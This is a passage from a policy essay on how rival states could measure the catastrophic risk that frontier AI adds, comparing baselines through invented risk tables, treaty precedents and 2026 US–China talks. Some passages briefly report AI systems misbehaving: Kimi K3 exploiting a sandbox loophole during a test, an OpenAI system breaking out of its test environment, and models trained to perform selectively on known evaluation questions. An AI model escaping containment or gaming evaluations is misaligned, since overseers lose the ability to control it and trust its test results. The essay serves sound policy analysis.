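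But a powerful state can do more about its rival than a mining company or Glover's scientist could. Preston was deciding on one mine and could not set India's climate policy. The scientist can't abolish the weapons programme by refusing a job. A leading AI state can offer to limit its own programme if the rival does the same, and until it has made that offer, it has weaker grounds for treating the rival's conduct as fixed.

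## Does measuring added risk favour the country that already leads?

If two states agree to limit how much risk their AI programmes add, the follower may suspect that the limit protects the leader. When the baseline includes every system now in use, any danger the leader has already created doesn't count as added risk, while the follower has to justify each step towards the same position. The leader, in turn, can complain that the limit is likely to stop it first, because only its next system will go beyond anything that exists.

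### How the leader's share drops out

In the two-state example, the annual risk is 1.4%, and the leader's existing systems account for 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points of that, depending on the baseline. If a regulator adopts a moving baseline today, it measures added risk from 1.4%. The leader then reports no added risk for the systems it already has, but the follower reports added risk if it builds the same ones. Trade and climate negotiators argue over base years for the same reason.

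A ceiling on absolute risk has the same problem as a measure of marginal risk. If set at today's 1.4%, it would allow the leader's existing systems and block the follower's. The leader loses the advantage only if the ceiling is low enough that somebody has to withdraw a system, or if the baseline predates the leader's systems.

The leader may also have more say over which systems others are compared with, because its companies know the most about the strongest models. Williams and colleagues note that a company that adopts safety measures early can gain influence over later government rules. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. But a follower can choose its own standard of comparison, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed leading models in seven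 areas of risk against thresholds the laboratory had helped to write. Open-weight models also make better reference systems than the leader's closed ones, because anyone can test them, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

A baseline that includes the systems rivals are expected to build gives the leader a further advantage. If the leader predicts that a rival will soon build an equally dangerous system, it can exclude most of its next system's risk from its estimate of added risk, and it can make the same prediction for every later system.

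The argument that a country's next system adds no risk because its rival would have one anyway gets weaker as the country's lead gets longer. If the rival needs another eight months, the leader should count all the risk that its system adds until then. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, and he replied that the US was "leading China in AI" and should keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A government that claims to be far ahead can't easily also argue that its next system adds no risk.

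### Why the newest system looks worst

Williams and colleagues' comparison with biology also supports the leader's complaint. They note that people are less likely to accept the new risks from a novel pathogen than those from a virus that laboratories already study. By this logic, the leading country's models would always be treated like the novel pathogen. The EU's exemption from security measures has a similar effect, since it helps developers whose models are inferior to a downloadable one but not those at the frontier.

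The follower may not deserve this advantage, because a system that only matches existing ones still adds its own risk of loss of control. Systems behind the frontier do misbehave. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that during a cybersecurity test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

A comparison made on release day can also miss later dangers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards.

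### Two plans and four rules

Suppose the follower now plans to match the leader's existing systems, and the leader plans a more advanced system. The figures are again invented.

| World | Annual chance of catastrophe | Added to today's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.4% | – |
| The follower matches the leader | 1.5% | 0.1 points |
| The leader builds its next system | 1.8% | 0.4 points |
| Both go ahead | 1.9% | 0.5 points |

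A regulator could apply any of these four rules to the two plans:

| Rule | Follower's plan | Leader's plan | The lead | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added risk | Fails | Fails | Frozen | 1.4% |
| At most 0.2 points added to today's risk | Passes | Fails | Closes | 1.5% |
| No more dangerous than an existing system | Passes | Fails | Closes | 1.5% |
| At most 0.2 points added to a world with the rival's next system | Passes | Passes | Survives | 1.9% |

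In the last row, the leader assumes that the follower will build an equally advanced system whatever happens, which alone would raise the risk to 1.8%. Adding the leader's own system would raise it to 1.9%, so the leader reports 0.1 points and stays within the limit. The follower can likewise treat the leader's next system as certain and report that its own plan raises the risk from 1.8% to 1.9%. But if the leader's prediction is wrong and the follower only catches up with today's systems, the leader's new system has added 0.4 points, twice the limit.

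Two of these rules protect the lead. A ban on added risk stops both states where they are, so the leader stays ahead. The rival baseline lets both continue, which favours whichever state can build faster. The other two rules close the gap because they stop only the leader.

The 0.2-point rule closes the gap only because its limit is at least 0.1 points and less than 0.4. Below 0.1, both plans fail and the lead stays the same, while at 0.4 or above, both pass and the leader stays ahead. A leader that wanted to protect its position could therefore argue for a very strict limit or a very loose one, and it could defend the strict one on safety grounds.

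The third rule benefits the follower only if the leader's systems count as existing systems and outsiders can test them. If only downloadable models count, the follower fails as well, because it wants to match the leader's closed systems, which are more dangerous than anything people can download. If the leader's best system is secret, the follower may be unable to show that its own is no more dangerous.

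### Later rounds

Once the follower has caught up, the third rule stops both states at the same level. The 0.2-point rule doesn't, because the leader can split its next system into two releases that each add 0.2 points. Both releases pass, so the rule only delays the leader's full system. Krueger suggests in *marginal risk is bs* that a regulator could instead limit how fast a developer adds risk, but had not seen anyone propose this.

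A limit on the rate could apply to each company or to each country. In Krueger's example, ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month raise it by 10% together. A separate allowance for each company therefore favours the country with more companies, which may not be the leader. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, although probably very few of them are near the frontier. A national allowance would remove this advantage, but each government would have to divide its allowance among its companies.

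Rules that let other states catch up can also be worse for safety than rules that protect the lead. Suppose that ten states, instead of one, match the leader's existing systems, and each adds 0.1 points of risk. The second and third rules would allow all ten, and the risk would rise from 1.4% to 2.4%, compared with 1.8% if only the leader built its next system. The increase would be smaller if the main danger were misuse, but for loss of control, adding the ten increases together is about right.

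A follower that publishes its new model's weights also raises the open-weight baseline, so the leader can report less added risk for its own next system, which makes that system look safer. The leader's open-weight releases have the same effect on the follower's estimates.

### States that build no frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier AI programme, so they add no risk under any of these baselines, but a catastrophe could still reach them. If the two-state figures describe a worldwide danger, such a country faces an annual risk of 1.4% today, and its government will care much more about the last column of the second table than about who leads. It would prefer the ban on added risk. The rival baseline would be the worst for it, because the risk would rise to 1.9%, but that is also the only one of the four rules that lets both the leader and the follower do what they want.

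Absolute risk is the natural measure for a country in this position. Ziosi and colleagues describe an engineering standard that requires developers to identify everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. The standard gives the example of self-driving cars, which affect pedestrians as well as drivers. A pedestrian wants to know the chance of being hit, and knowing that the latest car adds little to the traffic doesn't tell them that.

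Campaigners in the UK have used an absolute figure in this way. The country is close to the pedestrian's position, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to UnHerd (2026), the campaign group that drafted it claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10–25%. UnHerd's commentator doubted the danger, and the range only reflects what some executives believe. But it covers the whole danger, so no company or country can reduce it by pointing to another. RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by a former UK defence secretary, also argues for a ban, on the grounds that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on it.

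A country without frontier AI needs to know the absolute risk to plan its defences, but it also needs to know how much risk the leader and the follower each add, so that it can decide whom to persuade. In the example, stopping the leader's plan would prevent four times as much added risk as stopping the follower's, and only a marginal estimate shows this.

Such countries also fear losing access to advanced AI and its benefits while still suffering most of its harms, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). In 2026 Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the restriction.

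A country that can use the leader's next system to fix its software might remove 0.2 (another invented figure) of the 0.4 points of risk that the system adds. A country without access faces all 0.4. The leader's estimate of its own net risk would then be only half the risk that its programme creates for an excluded country.

Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". The same gap largely determines how much risk a new closed system adds to an open-weight baseline. A rule that holds the leader back therefore reduces both the danger to other countries and what they lose if Washington cuts off their access. It would also delay the benefits of the next system for every country.

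These countries have little power to choose the rule alone. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match either country's AI, but argues that middle powers can keep some freedom to choose by working together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about defence against hacking.

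Middle powers could also measure added risk, so that the leading country doesn't define the reference systems alone. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for research on their role in AI, including as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements. However, the foundation wants more democracies to shape AI, and Beijing may not regard America's allies as neutral.

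### Would safety rules entrench American companies?

The dispute became concrete in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
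- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A country that is behind could read this as an admission that the plan would preserve the current ranking.

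Beijing responded within days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said they would hamper global governance, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). Lim thinks China wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. An analyst at the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

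Chinese officials had objected to great-power control of AI before Amodei's essay. In June another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In July China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security, and Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) presented it as a demand for equal sovereignty over AI. According to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026), Beijing favours a UN-led framework and says no nation or company can find effective solutions alone. These statements also serve China's interests, since a country in second place gains from equal treatment.

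The same government does take some of the dangers seriously. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. Thorbecke reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released that September, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. The objection is therefore at least partly about who sets the limits and who would be ahead when they took effect.

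Some Western critics share this suspicion. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) urged the UK to use its G20 presidency to promote global safeguards, which would need both the US and China.

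American and British commentators have also made the opposite complaint. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy as its own attempt to gain an advantage through rules. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Anthropic's proposed slowdown would help the country that is behind. Thorbecke replies that China already has burdensome AI regulations, so Washington can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction.

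Beijing's and Leavy's complaints can both be right, because they apply to different parts of the plan. Leavy fears that the follower will catch up, which it can do if only companies in democratic countries slow down. But if every country accepts the same limit on its rate of progress, the gap stays roughly as it is, as Beijing fears. A limit that applied only to systems beyond the current frontier would let the follower catch up and then keep the two countries level. That would suit Huawei's Eric Xu, who has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks that American developers debate.

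In the invented example, a Chinese negotiator could test the American position by proposing that neither country add more than 0.2 points to today's risk. China's plan would meet that limit but the US plan would not, so the US would have to give up its lead to accept. The US could reply by proposing a limit of zero, which would keep the total risk lower and also keep the US ahead. China could not tell from the offer alone whether the US made it to reduce risk or to protect its lead.

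## Could states agree on a common baseline?

Governments have already agreed on baselines for refineries near borders, modified crops, railways, farm subsidies and greenhouse gases. Each time, they had to decide which existing harms to exclude, and some countries benefited much more than others.

### Comparing a project with doing nothing

The United Nations' *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), usually known as the Espoo Convention, has 45 parties. It covers projects such as nuclear power stations and oil refineries that could harm a neighbouring country. Before approving one, a government must notify the neighbour, send it an assessment and consult it. Where appropriate, the assessment must cover the "no-action alternative", which is what would happen if nobody built the project. The assessors must also disclose their assumptions and gaps in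 their knowledge.

This helped neighbouring countries, although it gave them no veto. In the 2000s Romania objected to a shipping canal that Ukraine was dredging through the Danube delta, and the two governments disagreed about whether it would do significant harm across the border. A commission of three experts examined the dispute, as the convention allows, and concluded unanimously in 2006 that significant harm was likely. The finding couldn't stop the canal, but after it Ukraine could no longer credibly claim that there was nothing to discuss.

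Assessors work out the no-action alternative afresh for each project, so it doesn't go out of date, but the baseline moves. A refinery that opens this year becomes part of the baseline for a refinery proposed next year. This is why EU law separately requires developers to consider how their project's effects add to those of existing and approved projects.

Under the Espoo Convention, the country planning a project judges what everyone else would do in the meantime. That judgement rarely matters much for an oil refinery, but it is the most disputed part of the calculation for AI. A treaty that copied Espoo's wording would therefore leave each state free to put its rival's future programme in the baseline. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the convention.

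### As safe as what came before

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, had a problem like the one that makes absolute AI risk hard to estimate. Toxicologists test a pesticide by feeding animals far more of it than people would ever eat. They can't do this with a whole food, such as potatoes, because an animal can't eat enough of it. Many ordinary foods also contain substances that would probably fail such a test.

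The commission addressed this in FAO's *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment of Foods* (2003) by comparing a genetically modified plant with its "conventional counterpart", a related variety that people already eat safely. Assessors look only for new or altered hazards. Ideally, the counterpart is the modified plant's nearly identical parent, and researchers grow the two under the same conditions. Under the guideline, the result shows whether the new food is as safe as the old one, not whether it is absolutely safe.

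A simple footnote keeps this baseline from drifting as small changes add up. Foods from modern biotechnology aren't expected to serve as conventional counterparts for the foreseeable future, so a seed company can't compare its third modified maize with its second. The footnote isn't a permanent ban.

The guideline benefited seed companies, which don't have to prove that a maize plant is safe in every respect. It also benefited countries that export modified crops, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules presume that food-safety measures conforming to Codex standards are lawful, and an importing country needs a scientific justification for stricter rules.

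The method requires a counterpart with a history of safe use. When a modification greatly changes a food, as with some vegetable oils, assessors can also compare it with other conventional foods. An AI system that might escape human control has no such counterpart, so the method could cover only misuse.

France's GAMAB rule for railways also compares new with old. It applies to the system as a whole, so a new metro line may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. A 2013 EU regulation is more precise. A railway company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by calculating the risk explicitly, or by comparing its system with a "reference system". The reference system must have similar functions and operating conditions, must have proved acceptably safe in use, and must be one the regulator would still approve today. Old signalling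 equipment that no longer meets this last condition may therefore stay in service for years, but a company can't use it as the reference for a new system.

Operators gained because they could keep their existing equipment, and passengers gained because the standard tends to rise as operators retire old equipment. AI may not follow this pattern, because a second AI system as dangerous as the first can add its own chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Adding a second, equally safe railway gives each passenger the same protection as before.

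### Base years

Trade negotiators chose a past period as the baseline for the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, which took effect in 1995. It measures cuts in the most trade-distorting farm support against the 1986–88 level. Rich countries had to cut their totals by 20% over six years. The United States had spent about $23.9 billion a year in the base period, so it could still spend $19.1 billion a year after the cuts. A country that had spent nothing was limited to a percentage of the value of its farm output, usually 5% for rich countries and 10% for developing ones. World prices were low and support was unusually high in 1986–88, which made the big subsidisers' allowances larger.

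The formula has also become less accurate over time. When a government buys crops at a guaranteed price, the rules count the gap between that price and a fixed reference price from the base period as support. Suppose a government now pays farmers $300 a tonne for wheat and the world price is also $300. Farmers gain nothing, but with a reference price of $120, the rules count $180 a tonne as support. India has complained about this for years. In 2019, China, which joined later and has a reference period of 1996–98, lost a case that the United States had brought against it over wheat and rice. A fixed AI baseline could become inaccurate in the same way if, for instance, ordinary hacking became much more common for reasons unrelated to AI.

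The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most countries' emission cuts from 1990. This suited Germany, where East German industry had collapsed after that year, and the UK, which had been switching from coal to gas. It suited Russia even more, because Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and its emissions had already fallen by about a third. Russia therefore received a huge surplus of allowances for cuts that its climate policy hadn't caused. American emissions had risen since 1990, and the United States never ratified the protocol, although the base year was only one of its objections.

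Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped using a common base year for their emissions targets. The EU measures its target from 1990. The United States chose 2005, when its emissions were higher than in 1990, which made its promised cut look larger. In 2018, governments adopted guidance that each country should state its base year and the value in that year, so anyone can convert one pledge into the terms of another.

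The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, gave different countries different base years:

| Group | Base years | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and a few others | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

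Later base years let poorer countries increase their use of the gases before their limits began. They also gave those countries a reason to use more during the base years, since a higher baseline means a larger allowance. Even so, the United States and China have ratified the amendment. Agreement was easier because governments could count the gases in tonnes, substitutes existed, and a fund paid many of the poorer countries' costs.

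### Four options for AI

Each of these precedents suggests something a treaty on AI could do.

| Option | Cost to the leader | Cost to the follower | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | An early date counts nearly everything it has built | A recent date leaves it little room to catch up | What people could do on that date |
| A list of reference models, revised periodically | Its next system is the first to exceed the list | It may have to match models that it can't test | Dangerous abilities of listed and new models |
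| A ceiling on absolute risk, divided among states | It may have to withdraw systems | It accepts a quota, perhaps permanently | The chance of catastrophe and each state's share |
| Reports against all three baselines | It reveals how much it thinks it adds | The same | The same chances, though rough ranges would do |

**A fixed date** is easy to state and stops small increases from disappearing into the baseline, but states would bargain over which date to use. If two states measured from the day they signed, the leader would keep its existing systems without having to account for them, just as the big subsidisers kept their allowances. If they measured from 2023, the leader would be in America's position at Kyoto, because most of the growth since then would be its own.

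The Kigali compromise set different base dates for different groups of countries. In the earlier invented example, the annual chance of catastrophe is 1.4%. Suppose the leader's base date is today and the follower's is two years away. If the follower uses those two years to match the leader's existing systems, the risk rises to 1.5%, which the leader might accept. But whatever the follower built by then would count as its starting point, so it would have an incentive to build more. If it rushed to match the leader's planned next system, the risk would rise to 1.8%. Negotiators could remove this incentive by setting the follower's limit at the leader's present level, whatever the follower had built by the base date.

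Testers would also need a way to reproduce the baseline. Codex assessors can plant the old variety of maize beside the new one, but people can't go back to working in a world without chatbots. States could approximate the baseline by keeping sealed copies of the models from the base date, along with the tasks used to test them. Companies would have to hand over closed models that they might otherwise delete.

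States could agree on a **reference list** of particular models. A new model would pass if it were no more dangerous than those on the list, or not much more. This is the most testable of the four options, at least for misuse, because both governments could run the same tests on the same models.

The difficult part is deciding when to revise the list. If every revision adds the most dangerous model that passed, the limit rises in small steps, as it does with an open-weight baseline. But if either state can veto a revision, the list may never change, which would make it equivalent to a baseline fixed at a certain date.

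The food and railway rules suggest a solution. A new model could join the list only if independent testers had found it acceptable on its own and it was no more dangerous than the one it replaced. Released models wouldn't join automatically. The leader would object that open-weight models keep improving whatever the list contains, so the rule would eventually restrict a product while criminals downloaded a better one. That objection is fair, so the treaty would also need to cover the release of weights.

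States would also have to agree on which models to name in the baseline. Downloadable models are the easiest to test. The leader might prefer its own closed models, which would set a higher limit, but it would then have to let the follower's testers examine them.

States could agree on a ceiling for the total chance of a catastrophe, which is what most of the world cares about, but they would also have to agree on how much of that risk each may cause. In the invented example, open-weight models alone produce a risk of 0.9%. The two states add 0.5 percentage points, of which the Shapley value assigns 0.35 to the leader and 0.15 to the follower. If they agree to a ceiling of 1.2%, they have only 0.3 points to share, because nobody can recall the open-weight models.

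| Rule for dividing the 0.3 points | Leader's allowance | Follower's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut by the same percentage | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Equal shares | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| By population, if the follower has three-quarters of the people | 0.075 | 0.225 |

Equal percentage cuts would require both states to reduce the risk they add by 40%. Equal shares would require the leader to cut its risk by more than half and the follower to cut nothing. Shares based on population would let the follower's risk grow by half. All three rules keep total risk within the same ceiling, so states can't choose between them on safety grounds.

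Rival powers have agreed on how to share a limit before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, which roughly matched the strength of their existing fleets. Japan had asked for 10:10:7. It accepted less, came to resent the ratio, and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Still, the treaty stopped an expensive battleship race for more than a decade. This was possible because anyone could count the ships and estimate their tonnage.

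States cannot count a probability, so they would have to rely on estimates. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, let alone on how to divide them. If estimates of the leader's 0.35 points could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 1.05. The leader could then claim to comply with two of the three rules in the table without changing anything, while the follower could accuse it of breaking all three. States could instead limit something they can count, such as the computing power used for training. This would be closer to a limit on tonnage, but a more efficient method can produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

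**Reports against every baseline.** The last option is to require states to publish their estimates against all the baselines, rather than look for the right one. This would work best if states also published the estimates they subtract to get those figures.

Suppose the leader and the follower still agree about the first three worlds in the invented example, but the follower now thinks the leader's systems are more dangerous than the leader does.

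| Annual chance of catastrophe (invented) | Leader's report | Follower's report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Open-weight models only | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Open-weight models and the follower's systems | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Open-weight models and the leader's systems | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Everything | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| **Added by all AI** | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| **Added by own programme to open-weight models** | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
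| **Added by own programme to open-weight models and the rival's systems** | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The last two rows are the same as when the governments agreed about everything, so a reader would not have seen the dispute if each government had published only what its own programme added. The full report shows that both governments accept the figures for open-weight models and for the follower's systems, but the follower thinks the leader's programme adds 0.8 points to the open-weight world, twice the leader's own estimate. Negotiators would then know to focus on the leader's systems. With only two states, averaging the last two rows also gives each state's Shapley value.

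Governments could start with test results before trying to estimate probabilities. Suppose four groups of 100 people each attempt a laboratory task. Ten succeed with only the web, 30 with the best downloadable models as well, 35 when they can also use the rival's best public model, and 40 when they can also use the new model. The success rate with the new model is 30, 10 and 5 percentage points higher than in the three comparison groups. A single trial would therefore give a result for each baseline, but it would need many more people to measure the smallest difference reliably, and keeping the web-only group from using AI would be as hard as in existing trials.

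Espoo and the Paris guidance are precedents for this approach, since both make countries disclose a comparison but leave the decision to them. The main weakness is that a government could publish every figure and still build whatever it liked. It could also invent figures or withhold those that depended on secret systems. Predicting a rival's programme may encourage the rival to start it, so states should report existing systems separately from those they only expect.

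### What states have agreed so far

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China signed, contains something close to a baseline. It attributes particular risks to models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the baseline is fixed at about the level of GPT-4, which many downloadable models have since passed. If it means the day someone reads the declaration, the baseline moves over time. The signatories didn't have to choose between these readings because no duty depended on the choice.

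In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making or using chemical or biological weapons. Whether help is meaningful depends on what those actors could do without it, but the ministers didn't specify whether they would otherwise have a library, a search engine or an older chatbot.

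The ministers were clearer about the risk from which the baseline is subtracted. They referred to a model's abilities "without appropriate mitigations", which means the inherent risk before safeguards. They used no comparative wording for models that evade human oversight, which makes sense because that danger can't exist without AI.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments didn't agree on a threshold in Paris, and the United States and the UK didn't sign the summit's declaration. China attended the ministerial meetings in Seoul but didn't join the agreements, MLex (2024) reported.

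Government testers have made more progress than ministers. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, later renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered ten languages, and a third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

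These exercises aimed to improve testing, and none estimated how much catastrophe risk a model adds. But if two allied institutes can get different scores from one model because they set up the test differently, so can two rival governments, and they could mistake the gap for dishonesty. A treaty that named reference models but not the testing procedure would make that dispute more likely. China isn't a member of the network, but anyone who downloads its companies' models can test them, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

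In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a forum that includes China, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research each year and doesn't prescribe policy. Within that role, it could define the three baselines and show how to convert between them. But its remit excludes military AI, so it can't assess some of the systems that rival states fear most. The United States also voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

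### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a common baseline, began regular talks in 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. The summit brought no major breakthrough. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards and President Trump resisted curbs.

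The United States and China don't use the same name for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council describing one on "AI". The two terms may mean the same thing, since Trump uses the American one as a replacement for "AI". But many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. If American officials adopted that meaning, the talks would exclude today's models and most of the risk that any baseline could help to measure. Trump didn't go into a definition when he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

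Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail before that meeting. Through the dialogue, the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also discuss how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

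A threshold for warning another state about a dangerous AI model can include a baseline. If each state must warn the other when one of its models can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, the threshold rises as more capable models are released for download. A Chinese company could then match an American model that had alarmed the US government a year earlier without triggering a warning, because a similar model could already be downloaded. A threshold based on a fixed ability, such as completing a long attack on a company network without help, would require a warning regardless of what other models can do.

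The main result from Shenzhen avoids the problem of agreeing on a baseline. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A state that leaves humans out breaks this rule even if its rival did so first and the added danger is small. The leaders could therefore agree on it without estimating any risk or deciding who was ahead. However, neither side has explained how the rule will work, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

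### What is within reach

Only reporting, of the four options, is realistic soon, and probably only in a reduced form. Neither government has published even one probability of an AI catastrophe, so they are unlikely to start by exchanging five probabilities. But they already plan to share testing methods. They could agree to test how much two downloadable models, such as Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, help with biology and hacking, and to state the comparison group for every result. Each side could check the other's work by running the same models.

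Even this would be awkward, because good test questions about biological weapons are dangerous to share, and developers can train a model to do well or badly on questions they have seen. A government might also make little effort to draw out the worst behaviour of its own companies' models. The two sides could deal with these problems by testing each other's models, as they are free to do with open weights, and by exchanging procedures and scores while keeping the most sensitive questions secret.

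The same exchange would produce most of what a reference list needs. Turning the list into a limit would be harder, because the leader's next system would be the first to breach it. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A government that regards its lead as a safety measure won't readily sign a rule that lets its rival catch up, and Beijing has little reason to accept one that keeps it behind.

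The two countries would have the same conflict over which date to use for a fixed baseline. One might still work for a narrow ability where neither country gains much from going first, such as giving amateurs practical help with a pathogen. Both governments could permanently use the performance of people without AI as the baseline for that task, while continuing to compete over everything else. The WTO's experience suggests they should also agree in advance on how to correct the baseline if people's unaided performance changes.

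A ceiling on catastrophe risk, divided into national shares, is the furthest from being achievable. Even if the United States and China trusted each other fully, they could not measure their shares. They would need either a much better method of estimating the risk or a substitute that inspectors could count.

Other countries don't need to wait for the United States or China. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already uses several baselines, could publish the results side by side for each danger, and other institutes in the network could use the same format. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing there on what their alert channel should report would be a more achievable first step than choosing a baseline. For example, a system that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, could trigger a warning without comparison to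 a baseline.
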